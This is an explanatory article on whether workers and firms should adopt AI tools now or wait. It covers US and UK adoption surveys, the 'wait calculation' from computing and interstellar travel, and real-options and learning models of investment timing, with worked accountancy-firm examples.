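# The Option Value of Delaying AI Adoption While Tools Change Fast

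## The choice between learning AI tools now and waiting

The option value of delaying AI adoption is the value to a worker or firm of being able to decide about AI tools later, with more information, instead of committing now. AI tools here are products such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision). The question of whether to wait arises because developers replace these products so quickly. A payroll clerk may spend a month mastering one assistant, and an accountancy firm may pay a contractor to connect it to the client files. A year later, a newer product may do the same work without that training or connection. The month and the contractor's fee would then look wasted, but if the clerk and the firm had waited, they would have gone a year without the old assistant's help and what they learned from using it.

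### What people mean by waiting

People who say they are waiting on AI may be doing any of four different things, each with its own drawbacks. Suppose the accountancy firm from the earlier example has 40 accountants.

The firm could keep AI out of the office altogether. It would spend nothing and own nothing that a new product could make obsolete. But it would give up the entire present gain from the tools, however large, and learn nothing first-hand, so when the partners revisit the question next year, they would have to rely on what salespeople and newspapers have told them.

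Casual use is a partial form of waiting. Staff ask a chatbot to polish a letter or look up a rule, but the firm provides no training and changes no procedures. It gets some of the gain for little or no money, and staff get a rough sense of what the tools can do. It misses any gain that depends on practice or on reorganizing the work. It also lacks reliable knowledge of how well the tools work, because it has only the impressions of 40 people and no measurements.

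A pilot is a limited trial meant to help the firm learn something before it commits to full deployment. Six of the accountants might prepare tax returns with an AI assistant for three months, while the partners compare their hours and errors with those of the other 34. Unlike casual use, a pilot is set up to answer a specific question, and somebody decides on a set date whether to deploy the tool. The firm loses three months of any gain the other 34 accountants would have made with the tool, and it cannot recover the cost of the trial if it decides against deployment.

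A firm could also delay only the commitments it cannot undo. It could give everyone a monthly subscription to use daily, while holding off on a custom link to the client database, a three-year contract and a reorganisation of departments. It would then give up only the gains that depend on those commitments, though these may be large. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) recounts a dinner at which human-resources executives said that a company might need to redesign whole workflows before it could get the benefits of AI. One of them had inherited a $10 million AI bill without a clear explanation of what the money had achieved.

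A single worker has the same choices on a smaller scale. They can ignore the tools, try them occasionally, test one on a single task for two weeks, or use them daily while putting off a long course in a particular product. Advice to wait is therefore poor unless it specifies what to delay. A firm that delays only its irreversible commitments may well use AI more heavily than a rival that describes itself as an adopter.

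### Sunk cost, option value and depreciation

A sunk cost is money or time that the spender cannot recover, such as what a tenant spends on painting a rented flat. Someone deciding whether to learn an AI tool now or wait has not yet spent that money or time, so the full amount counts in the decision, because it is what they risk losing if the tool goes out of date. The usual textbook warning that sunk costs should not sway a present decision applies to past spending.

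Option value is the worth of keeping a decision open. A traveller who buys a refundable train ticket for $60, when a fixed one costs $40, pays $20 for the right to decide later. That right is worth something only if the traveller might learn something before departure that would change the plan. Similarly, delaying AI adoption has option value only if the firm might learn something in the coming months (about the tools, their prices or its own needs) that would change its choice, and if adopting now involves a sunk cost. Without a sunk cost, the firm could start today and reverse its decision when it learned more.

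Depreciation is the loss of value over time. If a $20,000 car loses 20% of its value each year, it is worth $16,000 after one year, $12,800 after two and $10,240 after three. Its depreciation rate is 20% a year, and its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is a little over three years. For a constant yearly rate *d*, the half-life in years is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *d*), so a rate of 50% means a half-life of one year. Skills and software systems also depreciate. A skill can lose value even if its owner forgets nothing, because the tools around it change.

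How much of a skill stays useful when an AI tool changes depends on whether the skill is tool-specific or transferable. A tool-specific skill works with only one tool or version, like knowing the exact phrase that makes one version of a chatbot produce a tidy table. Spotting a wrong figure in that table is a transferable skill, because it remains useful with other tools. Most practice with a tool builds some of both.

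### What a user can cancel

A monthly subscription is the clearest example of a reversible commitment, because the firm can cancel at any time. Analysts of payment records have to account for these cancellations. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which covers 4.6 million firms between 2019 and 2025, counts a business as an "adopter" permanently once it has paid for an AI service, but as a "user" only in the periods when it pays.

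Cancelling a subscription does not recover the time spent learning the tool. If a worker whose time costs $30 an hour spends 30 hours learning a tool with a $20 monthly subscription, the learning costs $900, as much as 45 months of the subscription. The subscription price is therefore a bad guide to how much the user could lose. System integration, the work of connecting a tool to a firm's databases, permissions and procedures, is also a sunk cost, because the firm cannot sell the connection to anybody else.

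The questionnaire for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), a survey of US businesses, lists changes that a firm may have made in order to use AI. They include cloud services, which a firm can stop renting; specialised equipment, which it can perhaps resell at a loss; and staff training, new workflows and outside help with integration, for which it cannot recover the outlay. A firm can also answer that it made no changes. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, most of the state's AI-using businesses had made no operational changes to support AI. These firms may have taken other risks on AI, but they have not sunk much into reorganising for it.

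*AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of nearly 700 small and medium British firms from early 2026. Over half used AI in some form, mostly through widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Only around one in ten had a bespoke system, which is the hardest kind of purchase to undo.

### How many firms and workers use AI, and how deeply

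The main official US source is the same Census Bureau survey, which goes out every two weeks to part of a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about the use of AI "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so the older and newer figures do not form one series. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of employer businesses using AI under the wider question rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

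Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" since October 2026 because of an executive order on terminology. The reported rate of AI use moved from 24.6% to 24.2% at the switch and then rose again, so the new wording seems to have made little difference. AI use varied more with firm size. Averaging six successive surveys up to early October, Willison found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

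Other sources give much higher figures, largely because they measure different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in its data pay for an AI product, but those businesses all make transactions through the payments company Ramp and are not a representative sample. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) cites the Ramp figure alongside a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 36% of respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys businesses and individuals separately.

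| Who | What counts as use | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Start of November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| UK businesses with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% | ONS |
| US businesses in Ramp's data | A payment for AI during the month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
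| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, as executives report it | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Organisations in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |
| US workers | Generative AI for the job | Early 2026 | 43% | ONS |
| Workers in Great Britain | AI for work or education | May to June 2026 | 55% | ONS |

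AI use is more common among workers than among firms in both countries. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared surveys for late 2025 and found that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, while about 18% of firms had adopted AI. Part of that gap exists because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Part may come from people using chatbots at work without their employer having decided to adopt AI.

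Most business use of AI is shallow. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed US picture in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, using an AI supplement that the Census Bureau added to its business survey between November 2025 and early 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer of the 15 functions listed, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to augment tasks, meaning that it helped employees with work they still did themselves. Bonney and colleagues note that the roughly 117,000 businesses that responded were only about 10% of those asked, so the estimates could be off if keen AI users were more or less likely to respond than other firms.

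In the same study, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. These reductions were associated with heavier commitment to AI, in the form of use across many functions and operational investment. After accounting for those two factors, Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between employment reductions and lighter use, by workers in their own tasks. They also found that firms with better commercial performance had integrated AI more broadly, but this correlation does not show whether AI helped the firms or thriving firms had more to spend on it.

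In Britain, the number of businesses using AI has grown much faster than the extent to which they use it. The share of businesses with AI has nearly tripled from about 12% in late 2023, while the average number of AI technologies per user rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. Only 10% of AI-using businesses told the ONS that they used it extensively, and only 11% of all businesses with at least ten employees had given AI-related training to more than half their workforce. More than two-thirds of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

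### Why low use is not evidence of deliberate waiting

A firm that deliberately waits to adopt AI expects some benefit from using it today but holds back because it expects to do better by starting later. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and the rest rarely give this kind of reason for not using it.

Many businesses with no plans to use AI see no need for it, so they are not deciding when to adopt it. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith reports that about 63% of the state's firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months said it was not applicable to their business. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, about 22% cited privacy or security, and 7% cited cost; firms could choose more than one reason. Smith adds that the state's results are close to the national ones. Technopolis Group summarised an earlier UK survey in which 80% of businesses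 neither used AI nor planned to, and the main barriers were the lack of an identified need and limited skills.

Some firms that answer "not applicable" may mean that today's products do nothing for them and that they will look again later. The Census Bureau's questionnaire offers no way to identify these firms. The answer closest to deliberate delay is that AI "is not a mature enough technology yet", but it combines firms for which current tools don't work with firms that could profit now but would rather buy the next version. No answer covers the second group alone.

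Workers' reasons for not using AI don't look strategic either. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren't using AI*, reports Gallup data showing that nearly half of non-users had ethical objections or worries about data privacy and security. Others feared that AI would replace them, or felt unprepared. Some large firms are delaying on purpose, but for reasons unrelated to how fast the tools are improving. Peck describes companies that put off major changes because of security concerns, including banks that worry about being liable when an AI agent buys something a customer did not want.

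The adoption rate can also lead to an undercount of waiting firms, because many firms that count as users are waiting in one of the senses above. A business that has deliberately postponed every larger investment until the tools settle down still answers "yes" to the Census Bureau's question if its staff draft emails with a chatbot. So the adoption rate sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of firms that have chosen to delay.

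### The two opposed positions

One view is that early users build a lasting lead, because practice and reorganised work accumulate and latecomers cannot acquire them quickly. The opposite view is that early users spend their effort on things that soon become useless, because each new tool generation (the period in which one way of working with an AI tool stays current) lets latecomers start level with early users without having put effort into the last one.

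In the commentary *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ryan McManus, an adviser to company boards, argues that companies should adopt AI quickly. He warns that cautious firms "have competitors that won't wait". The literature in favor of waiting includes an argument by the management scholar Ethan Mollick about when a later start can overtake an earlier one.

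McManus's main example is the carmaker Ford, which installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems that were supposed to replace veteran engineers. The systems fell short, and Ford lost time and money. It then rehired veteran engineers, who trained the systems and mentored younger staff, and the company returned to the top of the J.D. Power quality rankings. Advocates of early adoption can point to what Ford learned, and sceptics to what it spent on the first attempt, but neither can say how Ford would have done if it had started two years later with better cameras and its engineers still in place.

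## When a later start finishes first

Ford's decision would have been easier if the company had known exactly how fast inspection cameras would improve. Without uncertainty, choosing between starting and waiting is simple arithmetic, and the later start sometimes finishes first. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues did this arithmetic for computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The five astronomers wrote the paper partly as a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

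### How long a job must be before waiting pays

Suppose an astronomer has a fixed budget and a calculation that would take *N* months on the best computer the budget can buy today. The astronomer can buy that computer now, or wait *s* months and buy a faster one, but must then use the same machine until the calculation ends. If speed doubles every *D* months, a computer bought after *s* months runs 2^(*s*/*D*) times as fast as today's. Counting from today, the calculation ends after

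*s* + *N* / 2^(*s*/*D*) months.

Waiting makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Gottbrath and colleagues took *D* from Moore's law, the observation that the computing power available at a given price doubles about every 18 months. Each additional month of waiting therefore shortens the calculation by about ln 2/18, or 3.9%. That cuts about a month and a half from a 40-month calculation, so the astronomer finishes sooner by waiting the month. It cuts less than two weeks from a 10-month calculation, so the astronomer should start immediately.

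The gain and the loss from waiting are equal when the calculation would take *D*/ln 2 months, which is 26 months if *D* is 18. Any shorter job finishes earliest if it starts at once. With a longer job, the astronomer should wait until a new computer could do it in exactly 26 months. Setting *N* / 2^(*s*/*D*) equal to *D*/ln 2 and solving for *s* gives the best delay:

*s* = (*D*/ln 2) · ln(*N* · ln 2/*D*).

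For a job of 41.2 months, the best delay is a year. The astronomer then computes for 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than by starting at once. The saving is small for such a long job, but the astronomer also gets a year off. Someone with a 40-month job could wait two years and finish at about the same time as a colleague who started immediately.

Metcalfe (2001) checked a real project against this rule in *Computational Asteroseismology*, a doctoral thesis on the interiors of stars. Metcalfe had linked 64 cheap PCs into one machine for about $25,000. The calculations took less than 26 months, so building the machine straight away had been better than waiting a year.

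### Starting now and upgrading on the way

This model assumes that the astronomer can never replace the computer. In *Simulations*, Frenkel (2012) derived the same threshold (2.17 years) and called this assumption somewhat unrealistic. The assumption matters even more for AI tools, because a user can often replace them in the middle of a job.

Suppose the accountancy firm wants to turn its old paper files into a searchable database. The job would take 24 months if the firm started now and used today's AI tool throughout. Suppose also that the speed of the best available tool doubles every six months. The six-month figure is only an illustration, since the rate of AI progress depends heavily on how it is measured.

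If the firm can choose only one tool, it should wait. The critical length is 6/ln 2, or 8.66 months, and the job is 2.77 times as long as that. The best delay is therefore 8.66 × ln 2.77, which is 8.8 months. By then the best tool is 2.77 times as fast as today's and does the job in 8.66 months, so the firm finishes after 17.5 months.

Now suppose the firm starts today and always uses the newest tool, without losing any time or finished work when it switches. After *t* months it works at 2^(*t*/6) times today's speed, so by month *T* it has done the equivalent of 8.66 × (2^(*T*/6) − 1) months of work at today's speed. This total reaches 24 when 2^(*T*/6) is 3.77, so the firm finishes in about 11.5 months, six months sooner than by waiting.

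The firm can beat the waiting strategy without upgrading constantly. Replacing the tool every six months would finish the job in 13.5 months, and replacing it once, at around month nine, would finish it in 14.3. That single switch could cause about three months of disruption before waiting became the better plan. If upgrades involve no expense or disruption, delay never helps in this model, because a firm that waits has less finished work when each new tool arrives. Delay can therefore help only if the firm can't upgrade midway, or if upgrading is expensive or disruptive. A firm may also be able to upgrade only partially, so that its installed system captures some of the later progress but not all of it.

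Metcalfe's experience shows the drawback of ruling out upgrades. The thesis estimates that with motherboards costing a few hundred dollars more, the machine's speed could later have been nearly tripled by buying only new processors.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to companies that train AI models. A developer with a deadline can start training early or wait for better chips. The computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every two and a half years, which means no training run should last longer than 3.6 years. But training budgets were growing even faster. A developer that has to commit its whole budget at the start should therefore wait for a larger budget too, which cuts the longest sensible run to about nine months. If it can add chips during the run as money comes in, the limit goes back up to 3.6 years.

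Training methods also improve, but a developer may be stuck with the one it started with. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026 and found a limit of about ten months if the developer can add chips midway but can't change its method. These calculations are about what developers should do, so they don't show how long real developers wait.

A recent mathematics project benefited from a tool that arrived after it had started. In March 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began translating Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model called Gauss carried out the final stages in February 2026. The team had expected to need six more months with existing tools, according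 to *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026), an announcement by Math, Inc., the company behind Gauss. With Gauss, the remaining work took five days, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

The two years of work before that were useful. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* explains that mathematicians had to set out the blueprint and overall structure before Gauss could fill in the missing pieces. But Gauss then handled the larger 24-dimensional case in two weeks with only the original paper as input, so a team starting in 2026 might have needed much less preparation. The early starters also lost a planned student project when the AI finished the work. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had planned to base an undergraduate thesis on part of it.

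### From starships to chatbots

The best-known version of this reasoning is about a starship that nobody can upgrade after it leaves. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. A crew that leaves too early may find that people who left later, in a faster ship, have already settled there. If every crew expects a faster ship to overtake it, nobody leaves, which Kennedy called an incentive trap.

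Kennedy's "wait calculation" shows that the incentive to keep waiting eventually ends. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, summarises an example in which the trip would take 12,000 years at an achievable speed, and speed doubles every century. The formula above then gives a best delay of 638 years and a journey of 144. Kennedy's own figures, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), are 635 and 145. A crew that leaves after 690 years travels for 100 years but arrives slightly later than one that leaves after 638, because each extra year of waiting beyond that point saves less than a year of travel.

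In a race to solve a computing puzzle, a team that started computing years later nearly finished first. In 1999 the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest published a problem that required about 80 trillion squarings, one after another, so adding more computers would not help. The Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running a home PC for three and a half years. By then a rival team with a specialised chip and a new squaring method was on track to finish within weeks, after only two months of computing, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. Fabrot had told only close friends about his attempt because he feared that someone with a faster processor would overtake him, according to ScienceBlogs' *Top 50 cryptogram solved* (2019).

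*The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, a January 2024 essay by Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, applied the wait calculation to AI. It describes two of Mollick's own projects that OpenAI's GPT-4 had overtaken. One was a game, made with the board-game designer Justin Gary, that led teams through the innovation process and often gave them a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. While the two were considering an improved version, GPT-4 came out, and Mollick used it to build a tool that produced a few dozen ideas in minutes. For the other project, Mollick's team at Wharton Interactive had spent nearly a decade building games that taught business skills, along with software to make such games easier to create. By 2024, a chatbot given written instructions could do much of what the software had done.

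Mollick says the teams on both projects could have waited, but admits that this oversimplifies the story. The teams could not have built the AI versions without first learning how to design such games themselves. People had also used the games for years before GPT-4 existed, and would have lost that benefit if Mollick had waited.

For anyone considering a new project, the essay asks how good the current kind of AI will become and how fast. It then turns to the project itself:

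- How long will it realistically take?
- How much more advanced could AI be by then?
- Would the time saved with later tools exceed the time spent waiting for them?
- Will AI simply be able to do the whole task before the project ends, or change what the task means?

These questions follow the same logic as the formula, but a user has to estimate the inputs. Mollick argues that estimating them takes first-hand experience, and suggests at least ten hours of trying to get real work done with the best current model.

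Mollick also warns of two traps. In the learning trap, people who leave a task for a future AI miss what they would have learned by doing it. In the incentive trap, which differs from Kennedy's trap of the same name, people can always put a project off in the hope that AI will do it someday, so they may never act, and they lose the enjoyment of the work. Mollick advises readers not to take wait calculations too seriously, and would not let one prevent a project worth doing for its own sake.

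A reader commenting below the essay points out that a starship crew cannot adopt an engine invented after departure, but a team with an AI project can adopt a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (November 2026) similarly suggests that scientists may find it worth starting an ambitious project now, in the hope that more capable agents will help to finish it sooner.

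### Work that does not speed up

In the formula, better tools speed up the whole job. Suppose that half of the accountancy firm's 24 months is spent asking clients for missing papers, which no new tool makes faster. Only the other 12 months should be compared with the 8.66-month threshold. If the firm can choose only one tool and does nothing while it waits, its best delay is 2.8 months, and it finishes after 23.5 months instead of 24. If the tool could speed up only eight months of the work, the firm should not wait.

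The firm can do better by changing the order of the work, so that it starts the project now and delays only buying the tool. It could spend the first 12 months collecting the papers and then choose a tool. That tool would be four times as fast as today's and would finish the remaining work in three months, for a total of 15 months.

*You should delay engineering-heavy research*, an early 2025 post addressed to AI safety researchers, similarly suggests keeping many projects as written plans until AI can implement them. Its author found that AI had sped up writing research code much more than developing ideas. As a rough guide, the post assumes that coding time halves every year. A project would then take a quarter of the engineering time in two years, so researchers should have a reason to do it now.

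The author also reviewed five of their own papers from 2024 and concluded that about half had been mistimed. One relied on a competition platform that took a lot of work to build, and its findings were about models that were already out of date. The author thought it was right to publish a paper on a security weakness immediately, because such a finding loses value with delay. The author also makes an exception for projects that build lasting skills. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show why the length of a project is a poor guide to whether it should wait.

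### Gains that arrive every month

Many uses of AI are ongoing tasks with no end point. Suppose a tool available in March saves a payroll clerk 10 hours a month, and a better one released in September saves 20. A clerk who starts in March and switches in September saves 60 more hours by September than one who waits. After that, both save the same amount.

Waiting can still be right if learning takes long enough. If each tool takes 30 hours to learn and the first gives no help with the second, the early starter needs an extra 30 hours of learning to save 60. If each takes 80 hours, the early starter loses 20 hours. Waiting can also be right if users can't switch tools. A clerk tied to the March tool would save ten hours a month indefinitely, and the clerk who waited for the September tool would catch up after a year, ignoring learning time.

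### If progress slows or speeds up

The best delay also depends on the doubling time, and a forecast of that time may be wrong. The table shows when the accountancy firm would finish its original 24-month job if it planned for a doubling every six months but progress did not follow that pattern.

| Speed actually doubles every | Start now, keep the tool | Wait 8.8 months, keep the tool | Start now, upgrade continuously |
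|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24.0 months | 11.9 months | 8.1 months |
| 6 months | 24.0 months | 17.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 12 months | 24.0 months | 23.2 months | 15.1 months |
| 18 months | 24.0 months | 25.9 months | 17.0 months |
| Never | 24.0 months | 32.8 months | 24.0 months |

If progress stops, the firm that waited has lost 8.8 months for nothing. The firm that planned to upgrade is no worse off than if it had never had the option, although the table leaves out the cost of switching.

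Even long-established rates of progress can change. Frenkel described Moore's law as an extrapolation that would eventually fail, and Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, argues that computing power is still growing fast, though its growth is gradually slowing. Estimates of past progress can also differ widely. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used two centuries of speed records, from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe, and found that top speeds had doubled every 15 years. At that rate, rather than a doubling every century, the best delay before the 12,000-year trip to Barnard's Star falls from 638 years to about 137.

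Progress also depends on other people not waiting. A commenter on Centauri Dreams noted that if everybody put off buying computers until faster ones arrived, the sales that pay for development would collapse. A single accountancy firm can ignore its own effect on the market, but it can't assume that improvements will arrive at a steady pace. When Mollick's essay appeared, GPT-4 was still the best model more than a year after its preliminary release, so anyone who had put off a project that spring to wait for something better would still have been waiting.

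## The value of waiting under uncertainty

In the wait calculation, the firm is sure that it will eventually use a faster tool. If a firm doesn't know whether a tool will be profitable, it has another reason to wait, because it may learn enough in the meantime to decide against buying.

### A system that may not be worth its cost

Suppose the accountancy firm is considering an AI system that answers clients' routine tax questions. All sums are in thousands of dollars. The system costs 100 to install, none of which the firm can recover. In a year the firm will know whether clients accept the answers, even if it has not installed the system, because other accountancy firms already use it. The system will be worth 130 from then on if clients accept the answers and 80 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year, so it counts 110 received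 next year as 100 today.

If the firm deploys now, it pays 100 for a system that will be worth 105 on average in a year, or 95.5 today. It loses 4.5 before counting the system's first-year earnings. If the firm waits, it buys only in the good case and makes 30. An even chance of making 30 in a year is worth 13.6 today. Deploying now is therefore better only if first-year earnings exceed 18.2.

The usual textbook test is net present value (NPV), which is today's value of everything an investment will bring in, minus its cost. Here the NPV of deploying now is positive whenever first-year earnings exceed 4.5. If they are 10, the firm would make 5.5 by deploying now, but it would give up the chance to wait, and the investment with that chance is worth 13.6. The difference of about 8 is the option value of waiting. *Option value an introductory guide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines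 option value as the expected value of an investment with the chance to wait, minus its NPV without that chance.

Half of the 18.2 hurdle is the 9.1 in interest that the firm saves by paying a year later, which it would save even without uncertainty. The other 9.1 is today's value of an even chance of avoiding a loss of 20. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to delay only because the firm might regret the purchase. If the system could prove worth 180 instead of 130, the hurdle would still be 18.2, because the firm would end up owning the system in the good case whether it waited or not. If the bad outcome were 40 instead of 80, the hurdle would double to 36.4.

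Now suppose the firm rents the system, spends only 5 on setup that it can't recover, and the system is worth either 130 or 80 after rent. The firm would want the system in either case, so nothing it could learn by waiting would change its choice. Waiting would save only a year's interest on the 5, so deploying now is worthwhile if the system earns more than 0.45 in its first year.

That version also makes the system much cheaper. In a stricter comparison, the price stays at 100, but the firm pays 5 now and owes the other 95 in a year only if it keeps the system. The hurdle then falls from 18.2 to 2.7. Some of the drop is interest on the deferred 95, but the part of the hurdle due to the risk of loss also falls, from 9.1 to 2.3. The system is as uncertain as before, but waiting is less valuable because the firm can now back out of most of its commitment.

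### The investment threshold

Most investments have more than two possible outcomes, and most firms can invest on any date. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) and *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) show when to invest if a project's value changes continually. Economists call this approach real options because the right to invest later resembles a financial option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

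Let *I* be the sunk cost and *V* the present value of everything the project would earn if the firm invested today. *V* grows at an average rate μ a year but fluctuates around that trend. Its volatility σ is roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The firm should invest once *V* reaches

*V\** = *I* · β/(β − 1),

where β is the solution greater than 1 of the equation

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − *r* = 0,

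and *r* is the discount rate, which must be higher than μ.

The rule follows from three conditions. While the firm waits, the opportunity to invest pays no income, so its value must grow at the rate *r* on average. The opportunity is therefore worth *A* · *V*^β, where *A* is a constant. At the threshold, investing and keeping the opportunity are worth the same to the firm, so *A* · *V\**^β = *V\** − *I*. The two values must also change at the same rate with *V* there, so β · *A* · *V\**^(β−1) = 1. Otherwise the firm could do better with a different threshold. Dividing the second condition by the third gives *V\**/β = *V\** − *I*, which rearranges to the rule.

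*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this rule to firms' AI systems. Tewari, who works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, illustrates it with a discount rate of 10% and growth of 2.5% a year. The table shows what those rates imply for a system with a sunk cost of 100. The last column assumes that earnings grow at 2.5% forever, so *V* is the current yearly earnings divided by 0.075.

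| Volatility | β | Factor β/(β − 1) | Yearly earnings needed before investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.90 | 1.53 | 11.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.11 | 1.90 | 14.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.73 | 2.37 | 17.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 2.95 | 22.1 |

Under the NPV test, the firm would invest as soon as the system could earn 7.5 a year. Even at zero volatility, it should wait until earnings reach 10, because until then it saves more interest by waiting than it loses in earnings. Any increase in this threshold above 10 is due to uncertainty. At a volatility of 0.4, the firm should wait until the system is worth almost three times its cost.

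The tax-question system shows why volatility has this effect. If its possible values were 155 and 55 instead of 130 and 80, the average would still be 105, so deploying now would be worth the same. But the firm that waits would gain more in the good case and still lose nothing in the bad one, so the hurdle would rise from 18.2 to 29.5.

The threshold also rises with growth. At a volatility of 0.2, raising growth from 2.5% to 5% raises the factor from 1.90 to 2.64. As growth approaches the discount rate, the factor increases without limit and the firm never invests. Here μ is the growth in the project's value to the firm, so the speed of AI progress should not be used in its place. For example, an accountancy firm cannot charge twice as much for tax returns because its chatbot has become twice as capable.

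The formula also assumes that the opportunity never expires and that the installed system lasts forever. With growth of 2.5% and volatility of 0.2, a project worth exactly its cost today has only an even chance of reaching the threshold within about 19 years. That horizon may be sensible for a mine, but few people expect an AI product to be on sale that long. The exact factors therefore mean little for AI tools, although the reasoning behind them still holds.

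Liu's *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty* uses the same mathematics to compare a firm that relies on staff, one that relies on AI and two that combine them. AI output is either good or poor, and a higher probability of good output leads to earlier adoption, while more volatile demand for the firm's product delays it. The firm learns nothing about the AI by waiting, so unreliability matters only because it lowers the AI's average earnings. Liu's results therefore apply to waiting for the market to settle, and a firm unsure whether the AI works needs a model in which it can find out.

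### What a firm learns while it waits

Jensen built such a model in 1982. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of this literature, sets it out in detail. A firm faces a new technology that is either profitable or unprofitable on average, and begins with a belief *g*, the probability it gives to "profitable". In each period it receives one free report, which is favourable with probability θ₁ if the technology is profitable and with a lower probability θ₀ if it is not. After *n* reports, of which *k* were favourable, the firm's belief becomes

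1 / [1 + (θ₀/θ₁)^*k* · ((1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ₁))^(*n*−*k*) · (1 − *g*)/*g*].

Jensen proved that the firm should adopt as soon as this belief reaches a certain threshold, and wait until then.

Suppose 80% of reports about a profitable tool are favourable, compared with 40% of reports about an unprofitable one. A firm initially sees a 50% chance that a tool is profitable, then hears from five other firms. If four reports are favourable, its estimate rises to 84%. If only three are, it falls to 47%. If the firm adopts at a threshold of 80%, a single report can change its decision, and a chance run of favourable early reports can lead it to adopt an unprofitable tool. In Jensen's model, failing to adopt a profitable tool is only a temporary mistake, because reports keep coming at no cost and the firm eventually recognises that the tool is profitable.

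The firm loses that protection if every report costs money. McCardle (1985) showed that the firm then needs two thresholds, an upper one for adopting and a lower one for giving up. A firm that gives up stops collecting reports, so it can reject a profitable technology for good.

Waiting is most valuable to firms that learn a lot from it. According to Hoppe, in a later model by Jensen, firms that are better at obtaining and evaluating information learn faster but also demand more confidence before adopting, so they tend to adopt later. *Incomplete Information and Irreversible Investment* (Adams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result, that noisier information narrows the range of conditions in which a firm waits. A partner who reads trial results and talks to other firms each month therefore has a better case for waiting than one who only plans to look again next year.

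Crouzet and Eberly, economists at Northwestern University, show that uncertainty can increase investment instead of reducing it when a firm has to invest to learn how a project will turn out. The firm can still abandon the project after starting, and this option is more valuable when the possible outcomes vary more widely. Greater uncertainty therefore gives the firm a reason to start sooner.

Suppose the value of the tax-question system depends on the firm's own clients, so nobody can discover it without installing the system. The firm then learns nothing by waiting a year, and the hurdle falls from 18.2 to 9.1, which is the interest the firm would save by paying a year later. Now suppose the firm pays 5 at the start and, only if it keeps the system, the other 95 a year later. Starting is then worth 10.9, not counting first-year earnings. If the possible values are 155 and 55 instead of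 130 and 80, starting is worth 22.3.

A firm that delays adopting AI tools can learn from the news whether next year's models make fewer arithmetic errors or what they cost. But however long it waits, it won't learn from the news whether its own client files are tidy enough for an AI system to use, or whether its staff will check the answers.

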